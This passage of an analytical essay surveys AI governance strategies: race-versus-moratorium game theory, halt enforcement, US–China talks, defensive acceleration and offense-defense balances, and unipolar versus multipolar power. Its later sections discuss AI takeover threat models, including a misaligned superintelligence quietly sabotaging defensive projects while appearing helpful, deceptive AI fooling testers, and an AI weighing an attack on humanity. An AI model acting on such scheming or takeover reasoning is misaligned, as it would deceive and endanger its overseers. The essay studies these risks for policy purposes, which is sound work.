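If its rival halts, a state does better by halting too. If its rival races, the state faces the same risk of catastrophe whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. A mutual halt and a race are both stable outcomes, but each state prefers the mutual halt.

Whether the state should halt depends on how much it trusts its rival. With these numbers, it should halt if it thinks its rival is less than 60% likely to race. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% instead of 20%, it should halt only if it thinks its rival is less than 10% likely to race. Good verification is therefore most valuable when states think the danger is only moderately high. A second racer might also make a catastrophe more likely, and if it raised the risk from 20% to more than 28%, the state should halt even if its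 rival didn't.

### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed game between a leading state, the Frontrunner, and a trailing one, the Laggard. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre is a co-author.

Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves its chance of being first, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins never loses control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − A, where A is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction could be much worse than victory is good.

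The game has four possible "worlds", which differ in what the two states do when neither can gain by changing its own choice:

- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause.
- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Both could pause or both could race, as in the table above, and the result depends on what each expects of the other.
- **Subversion.** The Frontrunner pauses because it is worried about a catastrophe and likely to win anyway. The Laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up.

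The boundaries between these worlds depend on C, A, the capability gap and technological uncertainty (σ). Let q be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should also pause when C is at least (A/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1. If the rival races, the state should still pause when C is at least (0.85A/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1. Substituting numbers gives the following thresholds.

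| Situation | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to make it the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, A = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, A = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, A = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, A = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both make a pause easier to sustain. If the Frontrunner has a large lead, the Laggard has to fear a catastrophe more before it will pause, but once it does, the two states no longer need to trust each other, because the Frontrunner would pause anyway. In the last row, the result is Subversion if C is between about 1.0 and 3.7.

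Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. They accept that competition still dominates, but think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume. As evidence of rising concern about AI, they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This is weak evidence about how governments value C today, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and a government can fund a safety institute while it races.

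The thresholds are low partly because the game assumes that a state taking a smaller risk also gains less speed. If a government instead believed it could race just as fast with only a 1% chance of losing control, C in the first row would have to be about 38, not 1.6, for a mutual pause to be stable. Stability again depends mainly on how dangerous governments believe the technology to be.

The "moratorium" in this game is also temporary. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, without any risk. The result therefore doesn't show that states would accept an indefinite ban, which would deny both of them the prize. The case for pausing would also be weaker if some risk remained after a pause.

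### Cheating and cheaper AI

Barnett and Scher's precedents for giving up a dangerous technology are the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede that AI is likely to be much more useful in the short term than most technologies that countries have restricted. The convention is a weak precedent, since it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The Montreal Protocol worked much better, partly because industry could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals. Tool AI might be a similar substitute if it supplied most of what people wanted from superintelligence.

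A country can also leave an agreement openly. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 after a change of president, and Barnett and Scher want a halt to withstand such changes. A halt can work despite some violations, as long as other countries can respond before a violator reaches dangerous AI.

Enforcing a halt becomes harder as software improves. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a rate for computer vision at which the computing power needed halves every six months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in a little over eight years. Enforcing a halt would then require extraordinary surveillance of personal computers.

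A halt might slow this progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the halving time rose to two years, the same project would not fit on one chip for about 33 years. Governments could also restrict the publication of new methods or pay researchers to work on something else, as the United States did to keep former Soviet scientists away from nuclear weapons work. Barnett and Scher add that improvements may become harder to find, but they ask whether restricting chips would make people work harder on efficient software, which would defeat part of the purpose. Controlling hardware can probably delay such a project by years, perhaps decades, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

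### Lifting the halt and controlling the enforcer

A pause could also make the period after it more dangerous. If companies keep making chips while nobody is allowed to train larger models, they build up a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that developers can use once the pause ends. If that stock doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and better software would make each chip more useful. Developers could then skip several generations of AI at once. This would be particularly bad for safety plans like Google DeepMind's, which depend on testing methods on one generation before the next arrives.

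Governments could reduce the danger by raising the caps gradually, but this would require them to keep control of the chips after the moratorium officially ended, when companies would be most eager to use them. They could also limit chip production during the halt. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling the chip supply chain to lengthen the breakout time, which would also shrink the overhang. However, it would deprive people of chips for harmless uses, unless manufacturers could make chips that only run approved AI. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that restricts training but not hardware, but a weaker one against a halt that restricts both.

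The enforcement body could itself become a danger. Whoever controls most of the world's computing power could deny it to political opponents or secretly build the prohibited AI. Building limits into chips doesn't remove this problem, because a government that could change the limits remotely might disable a rival's data centres. Each country would want to check that the chips contained no hidden way to do this.

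Barnett and Scher propose a treaty that many countries enforce and that binds them all equally. They argue that this carries less risk of tyranny than a halt imposed by one country after it wins the race. This seems right, but it assumes that powerful members would obey rulings against themselves. The risk of tyranny also grows if inspections have to cover smaller and smaller computers, so the spread of cheap AI would make both abuse and cheating more likely.

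### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit AI development. They held a first AI dialogue before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, they agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term doesn't mean that the talks are mainly about AI far beyond human abilities.

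If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, a quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. But the analyst Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. They would also have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support at present.

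In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could eventually help them agree on a threshold for a halt, or at least on how large the risk is.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump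 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also does not limit what AI either country can build. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful".

The rivalry over chips continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they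 catch up, the United States and its allies can no longer control the supply of advanced chips by themselves, and a halt will depend even more on China's consent.

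## Defense first

People who put defense first expect dangerous AI to spread no matter what anyone does. Developers publish their models, thieves may steal others, and better software lets smaller computers do the same work. Vitalik Buterin guesses in *d/acc* (2025) that whatever is possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. If so, a treaty or a careful company can delay the danger but can't contain it forever. People will be safe only if the world can withstand attacks by those who have dangerous AI, or by the AI itself.

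The argument is weaker if the most dangerous AI continues to need enormous data centers, because governments could then control the hardware for a long time. It also assumes that defenses can be good enough, and whether they can depends on the kind of attack.

### From differential development to d/acc

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence which technologies came first. The order matters because a vaccine, for example, is far more useful if it arrives before a new disease does.

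In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made the idea more useful to governments and research funders by sorting protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that limit the harm it does, and those that replace it. For AI, alignment research would make the technology safer, better cybersecurity would limit the harm, and Aguirre's Tool AI would replace the most dangerous systems. Defense-first plans rely mainly on limiting the harm.

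In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) introduced the name defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and added the political condition that protection should not depend on giving a small group extreme power and hoping they use it wisely. The "d" therefore also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He argued that the search for profit would not produce defensive technologies on its own. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because countries agreed to restore it. But people had years to notice and respond to that problem, while a sudden attack with AI might leave them no time to respond.

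Critics in AI safety told Buterin that d/acc would take decades, while superintelligence might be only six years away. He called this the most compelling objection he had heard, and in 2025 he added two stopgaps. The first is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for companies that build or offer it, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. The second is a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, which he would support if liability seemed too weak. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies authorized them every week. The bodies could only authorize all the chips at once, so no government could exempt its own military.

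Later that year, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) argued that defense could also work against superintelligence. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) described "sanctuary technology" as systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to protect against the attack. One measure is how much defenders must spend to cancel out each extra dollar that attackers spend. Most countries can afford to be safe if that amount is ten cents, but a small group can threaten a large society if it is ten dollars.

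AI doesn't have one balance, because it helps attackers and defenders to different degrees in different fields.

| | Software security | Biological threats | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Software makers, and everyone who has to install their fixes | Governments, vaccine makers and the owners of buildings | Online platforms, and each person who wants protection |
| How fast protection spreads | Within days for devices that update themselves, over years for some old equipment | Over months for vaccines, over years for ventilation | Quickly as software, slowly if people distrust it |
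| Whether one failure is tolerable | Usually, but not in a power grid | Often not, because infections spread | Usually for one citizen, but not for a leader who commands an army |

In software, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. But a software maker can send the same fix to millions of users at almost no cost. Buterin expects defenders to win in the end because, if everyone has AI that is very good at finding flaws, developers can run it before they release a program and leave little for attackers to exploit. He admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. His argument also applies best to new software. A hospital can't rewrite the programs in its scanners, and may have to wait for a fix from a manufacturer that has little interest in updating them.

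Biological defenses take longer because many are physical. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. These are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone is protected. If each measure reached only half the population, independently of the others, the combined reduction would be less than threefold. A disease whose carriers would otherwise each infect two people would die out, but one whose carriers would each infect 15 would still spread quickly.

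Expert knowledge is becoming easier to obtain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. Answering questions well is not the same as being able to carry out an attack, but people can copy a model much faster than they can improve the air in the world's buildings.

Persuasion is different because people disagree about who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who steals a password is an attacker, but not that someone who makes a misleading political claim is one. Buterin therefore prefers voluntary tools to central censorship. One is Community Notes, which corrects social media posts with notes that users from across the political spectrum have approved. He also wants people to have a personal AI on their own devices that warns them about attempts to manipulate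 them. He thinks that in a crisis it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

Defensive tools tend to arrive late. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

### The defender's window

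The defender's window is the time between defenders getting a powerful new AI and attackers getting a comparable one without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, estimates how long this window lasts for hacking abilities. AISI compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

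On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also ran longer tests that required a model to attack a simulated network from start to finish. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older on these tests, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI puts the gap with closed models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate for cyber is at the upper end of the new range. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

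Once defenders get access to a new closed model, they have four to seven months before comparable open models arrive. Defenders who need nine months to find and patch their flaws would be exposed for two to five months. Nine months is only an illustration, since patching times vary enormously. With the gap of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, the same defenders would have been exposed for at most three months.

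A late start lengthens the exposure, to between five and eight months for a small hospital that doesn't get access until month 3. If defenders patch at a steady rate, 56% of the flaws remain at month 4 and 22% at month 7, so they should fix the most dangerous ones first. Patching everything in four months would close the gap.

Each new model also starts a new period in which attackers can exploit flaws before defenders patch them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would nearly quadruple during nine months of patching. Defenders might finish fixing everything one model could find just as its successors found more. The patches would still keep out attackers with older models,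 but defenders would have to keep patching indefinitely.

### Staged release

A developer can lengthen the window by releasing a model in stages. It can first let outside experts test the model, then give it to people who protect important systems, and later offer it to the public with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software. If defenders get a model two months before everyone else, and open models arrive four to seven months after the public release, defenders who need nine months are exposed for three months at most.

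One company's restraint works only if other developers are also careful. AISI tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month and found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on its own. Restraint may therefore protect defenders only until a competitor catches up, which can happen within weeks.

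Open models had not obviously caught up by the summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. This is a hopeful sign, though it doesn't show how far K3 trailed the April models in particular. AISI had warned that the lag it measured for earlier open models might not predict how soon others would match the April jump.

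K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Even if they had, people who download an open model can often remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies they have already downloaded. Price is no obstacle either, since the open models in AISI's July comparison cost less to run than the closed models they matched.

This evidence tests only half of the case for staged release. AISI's results show that defenders get some time, but not how well they use it. A fuller test would also count the serious flaws that defenders fixed before comparable open models appeared.

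### Dual use and weak incentives

Many protective technologies can also help attackers. An AI that finds security flaws in software can be used by thieves as well as by the software's maker, and methods for developing vaccines may help someone make a disease more dangerous. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify but doesn't think this invalidates the principle. Funders can start with the clearer cases, such as air filters or local supplies of food and power, which are of little use in an attack.

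Flaw-finding AI is a harder case because its effect depends on who gets it first. Buterin warns against treating open models simply as a threat, since defense is least realistic when one developer is far ahead. AISI emphasises that publishing a dangerous model is irreversible. Developers could address both concerns by giving defenders time to patch before releasing the model widely, but they would need to know how long patching takes and accept that some old equipment will never be patched.

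The other common objection is that defense doesn't pay. Suppose better ventilation costs a café $1,000 a year, saves its owner $300 in sick leave, and saves other people $2,000 by preventing infections. The ventilation is worth more than twice its cost, but the owner loses $700 a year by installing it.

If companies were liable for the harm an AI did with their hijacked computers, they would have a much better reason to secure them. Liability wouldn't work for the café, because people usually can't prove where they caught an infection.

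Buterin proposes new ways to distribute money to protections that benefit everyone. In his "deep funding" scheme, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgements to many other projects. He prefers small questions because people are bad at answering large ones. In one study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. The scheme could help donors choose projects well, but it does not raise the money.

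Private investors will pay for some of the work. 80,000 Hours advertised a defensive acceleration programme that covers founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. Private investment suits products people will buy for themselves, such as protection from scams. Governments will probably have to fund cleaner air in public buildings through taxes or require it through building regulations.

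### Where attack may stay ahead

Defenders may never gain the advantage in some fields. Barnett and Scher give biological weapons as an example, and Buterin concedes that his proposals for biological defense don't cover tiny armed drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. He thinks people could find ways to defend against these too, but says less about how.

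Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agrees that this is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. When protecting every potential victim is impractical, defense has to include monitoring and enforcement, which d/acc was supposed to make less necessary.

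Imperfect defenses can still deter an attack. If an AI values complete control of the world at 100, its present position at 60 and a failed attack at zero, it gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. Defenses that cut that chance from 95% to 50% would deter it, even though they would fail half the time. Buterin makes this argument about an AI that already has a powerful position. The argument wouldn't apply to a terrorist with nothing to lose, or to an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month.

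### Defense against superintelligence

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI immense powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

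His defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks the second-strongest AI may be no help. In that ending, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people can't rely on a personal AI to protect them. The superintelligence may also have absorbed its rivals or driven them out of business. It would then develop the defenses itself, and could sabotage any that threatened its plans. Even if there were several misaligned superintelligences, Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expects they would cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

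Tom Davidson, who also took part, thought people might notice the sabotage. A company could ask human experts for their best defensive ideas and compare them with the AI's. If the AI had missed an obviously good idea, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already neglect good ideas for making themselves accountable, and few people treat this as proof of bad intentions. A misaligned AI could likewise run impressive defensive projects while avoiding the ones that would work.

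They also disagreed about how far behind an aligned AI could be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that it would lose if it were six months behind, and that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month delay would matter less, because an AI takeover and the large-scale construction of physical infrastructure would both take years.

Kokotajlo seems right that defense against a superintelligence can't replace alignment, because the best defenders would be other very capable AI systems that people could trust. But some defenses don't require trust in an AI. People can test an air filter no matter who designed it. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that software lacks certain flaws, even if an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof. These defenses will be most useful if people install them before a superintelligence exists, and they would also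 protect against human attackers with weaker AI.

### Endgame or support

One advantage of defense over a permanent ban as an endgame is that people could eventually develop any technology, as long as the protection against it came first. But success in software would not make up for a failure in biology, so defenders would have to stay ahead indefinitely in every field where failure could be catastrophic, including fields that don't exist yet.

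Defense is more convincing as part of another plan. Buterin also wants alignment research, more transparency from AI companies and a slower approach to superintelligence, probably through a treaty on advanced hardware. He sees delay partly as a way to give defenders time. Supporters of a moratorium could use defense to limit the damage from any AI built despite the ban. The secure hardware that protects computers from hackers could also help inspectors verify a treaty.

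A moratorium would give defenders much longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, but they could easily waste that time. Buterin thinks a year of work at wartime intensity could be worth a hundred years of complacency. So governments that want a pause should decide beforehand what they will build during it and who will pay.

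## Polarity: one centre of power or many

Polarity is the number of independent centres of decisive power. A unipolar world has one and a multipolar world has several. The extreme unipolar case is a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

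The definition covers more than world dictatorship. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligence that guaranteed security in the background while people hardly noticed it. People living under a singleton could pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy. Bostrom also counts a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, if it spreads until everyone finds it worthwhile to join, so a singleton might not have a government. He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states and then to international organisations.

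### What to count

The number of centres of power depends on whether one counts AI systems, developers, states or enforcement regimes. For example, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they all belonged to one developer.

| Arrangement | AI systems | Developers | States | Regimes that can stop dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US national project that wins | Many copies of one model | One | Many, but one dominates | One |
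| Mutual sabotage | Several rival systems | Several | Several major powers | None in common |
| Widespread defensive AI | Many | Many | Many | Many, mostly local |
| Enforced global moratorium | Many, but no superintelligence | Many, within limits | Many | One |

The moratorium is the hardest of these to classify. Countries keep their own governments, taxes and armies, but none may develop AI beyond the threshold. The regime is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it controls only one activity. But the world is unipolar with respect to who may build superintelligence, as long as nobody can defy the rule.

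That condition may not hold for the strongest members. If the United States or China could leave without serious consequences, the moratorium would be an agreement among several powers that lasted only while each of them wanted it. The regime could also grow to control far more than AI development, for example if inspectors started with a few large data centres and ended up monitoring every laptop. Calling a moratorium "unipolar in AI development and multipolar in most other things" is therefore more informative than giving it a single label.

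### The case for one centre

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A single centre of power prevents war between equals and arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war. It can enforce limits on dangerous technology because the limits apply to everyone. It could also change what competition rewards, if competition would otherwise push humanity towards a future that nobody wants.

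Bostrom adds that a singleton created in advance might share the benefits of new technology more fairly than one imposed by whoever wins a race. This argument favours an agreed world order but does little to support a national project.

A more urgent argument assumes that alignment research succeeds. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) expects the first AGI to follow its owners' orders, because such an AGI is easier to build than one with good values of its own and because people who run AI projects like having power. Unless AI improves very suddenly, the first owners probably couldn't stop everyone else from building AGI without risking a war. AGI would then spread, and any owner could tell an AGI to hide, build self-copying factories, and keep improving until it could defeat everyone.

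Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. Each player gains by attacking, and the first to attack probably wins. Decent people would hesitate longest, so the winner would probably be somebody ruthless.

The risk of an attack rises sharply with the number of owners. If each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to attack, the chance that at least one is willing is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred. Herd points out that the world has survived a nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine nuclear powers.

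One commenter saw a contradiction, arguing that if the first attacker can win, the first owner can also carry out a pivotal act and prevent the spread. Herd answered that such an act could be possible but bloody, so careful owners might put it off until someone worse went first.

Another commenter argued that defenders could expand as fast as attackers and would start with far more resources. Herd replied that decent governments would be reluctant to turn the moon into a weapons factory, and that it is easier to release a lot of energy than to withstand it. His argument still depends heavily on the attacker staying hidden. Herd lists several powers jointly watching for secret factories as a possible solution, but the surveillance would have to be almost universal, which would bring the world close to having a single enforcement regime.

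A third reply was that every owner would have a superhuman adviser. If cooperation was better for nearly everyone, the AIs would say so, unless their owners told them not to. Herd agreed that good advice would help but was not sure that cooperation would be better. A fast-growing economy might make cooperation better, because each government could gain more from a share of the growth than from a risky attack, though this would do less to restrain a reckless teenager.

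After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely. His argument is a good reason to keep the number of owners small but a weaker reason to reduce it to one, since a few governments can watch each other much more easily than thousands of owners can.

### The case for several centres

Bostrom also gives the basic argument against a singleton, which is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. A badly run country today may lose ground to its competitors, and other countries may intervene. Its people can emigrate, copy foreign technology or take inspiration from a better society. None of this would help under a bad singleton. A good one could reduce the danger by keeping different societies within it, but they would last only as long as it allowed.

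*Stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could make a totalitarian regime last. War, internal resistance and the deaths of dictators have so far brought down or changed such regimes. AI could give a regime an overwhelming military lead and let it watch everyone who might resist. AI could also keep pursuing a dictator's goals after his death.

The best defenders of a multipolar world want some limit on how widely power is spread. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives only his own views, Ball (2026) argues that AI may let rulers do without taxpayers as well as soldiers and officials. He wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest, but he thinks the balance is also wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people. This seems a better position than full decentralisation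 because it accounts for Herd's worry about numbers.

Anthropic takes a similar view in its guidelines for its Claude models. It would be "reasonably optimistic" about a world with very advanced technology and roughly today's diversity and balance of power. It wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. But soldiers can each decide for themselves whether to obey, whereas all copies of Claude have the same training from the same developer. If that training is faulty, they may all obey.

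Several centres of power may also be better than one at finding mistakes. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. The comparison with AI applies only to errors that people survive.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology, adds that a single organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. The post also argues that the fight to control such an organisation would favour ruthless people. Its model for a safer system is seL4, an operating system core that isolates each component so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain control of the rest. The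 analogy is imperfect because a computer's components don't compete for power.

The post suggests that personal AIs could help separate powers cooperate by finding and negotiating agreements for their owners. AIs that could read each other's code might also cooperate where people would be too suspicious, since each could check in advance whether the other would keep an agreement. Two governments could use this only if each knew that the code it had read was the code the other was running.

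The last main argument for several centres is that people disagree about values, and a moral mistake by one centre doesn't bind the others. However, a world with several powerful states can still have only one centre of power within each state. A balance between governments limits what they can do to their own citizens much less than what they can do to each other. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites, even though the world is multipolar.

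Competition could also erode human control gradually, without any attack. A commenter on Herd's post thought this more plausible than a war between human owners. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human approval, and the same may be true of armies and governments. People would hand over a little more control each year, until most of the important players were AIs. Power might still be balanced among the players, but people would no longer be among them. Officials under a single world power could also come to rely too much on AI, though without pressure from rivals.

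### A numerical comparison

Suppose ten independent powers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The survival formula gives the world about a 37% chance of getting through a century. With only one such power, the chance is about 90%. But if there is a 30% chance that this power is a tyranny, the chance of a good outcome falls to about 63%.

These figures are invented, so it matters more how the result changes with the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing.

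| Assumption | Good outcome with several powers | Good outcome with one power |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 37% | 63% |
| 5% chance of tyranny | 37% | 86% |
| 60% chance of tyranny | 37% | 36% |
| Single power starts well but has a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny | 37% | 33% |
| Three powers instead of ten | 74% | 63% |
| Yearly risk of 0.01% per power | 90% | 69% |
| Thirty years instead of a century | 74% | 68% |
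| Half of each power's risk comes from a cause they all share | 58% | 63% |
| Powers prevent 60% of one another's catastrophes | 67% | 63% |
| Each pair of powers adds a 0.01% yearly risk of a catastrophic war | 23% | 63% |

The starting case favours a single power mainly because the alternative is ten powers, each a separate source of catastrophe for a hundred years. Two to four powers would be better than one. The length of time also matters, because the starting case counts the whole risk of tyranny at the outset, while the risk of catastrophe accumulates. Ten powers therefore do better than one for about the first 40 years and worse after that.

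If the powers' risks are not independent, the total risk can be higher or lower. If all ten powers use AI with the same hidden flaw, they may fail together. This makes the total risk lower than if they failed separately, because one failure is enough to end civilisation and ten at once do no more harm. Rivalry raises the total risk, because ten powers form 45 pairs and any pair could start a war. The case for several powers therefore depends on whether they mostly restrain or mostly provoke each other.

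The 30% chance of tyranny may be too high. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Both estimates cover every way the future might go, whereas the 30% applies only to worlds that already have a single centre of power. If such a world had a 20% chance of arising, an overall risk below 1% would put the chance of tyranny within it below 5%, and a single power would look much better. However, a tyranny that fell well short of totalitarianism, or lasted only a few centuries, could still be terrible.

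The comparison also assumes that none of the several powers is a tyranny. If three of the ten were tyrannies, many people would live under them, though they might have somewhere to escape to.

### Giving power back

Polarity during the transition need not match polarity at the end. Many independent countries could gradually create one world authority, or a single coalition could take control of AI temporarily and then disperse it. Herd hopes the first owners of AGI will declare a global moratorium, enforce it with their AGI and share the benefits widely. But in his plan they would then launch a superintelligence with good values, which would leave power concentrated.

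Suppose instead that a coalition stops all other projects for ten years, works on safety, and then passes the technology to ten independent powers. The table shows the chance of a good outcome over the whole century, assuming that the coalition's own yearly risk is 0.1% and that tyranny would follow if it refused to give up power.

| Yearly risk per power afterwards | 30% chance the coalition keeps power | 10% chance the coalition keeps power |
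|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 81% |

If the technology doesn't become safer during the ten years, the plan is slightly worse than having ten powers from the start, even with a fairly trustworthy coalition. If the risk falls tenfold but the coalition is no more trustworthy than the single power in the starting case, the result is 63%, the same as leaving that power in charge. The plan is clearly better than both alternatives only if the technology becomes much safer and the promise to disperse power is believable.

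A written promise would not be enough to bind a coalition that can stop every rival, because it could also stop anyone who tried to enforce the promise. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rules that exist on paper but can't restrain the powerful. The coalition could always excuse breaking its promise by saying that the other powers were not yet ready to handle AI safely, and it might be right. Outsiders could trust that judgement more if the members had agreed beforehand on the tests for readiness and on someone outside the coalition to apply them.

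The coalition's authority could also expire unless others renewed it. Buterin's proposed chips, which would stop working without weekly authorisation, suggest how this might work. A commenter on Herd's post proposed chips that would need a regular supply of single-use certificates from the treaty members as a whole. Herd doubted that such chips could resist a government that physically possessed them. At the least, outsiders would have to inspect the chips before the coalition became dominant.

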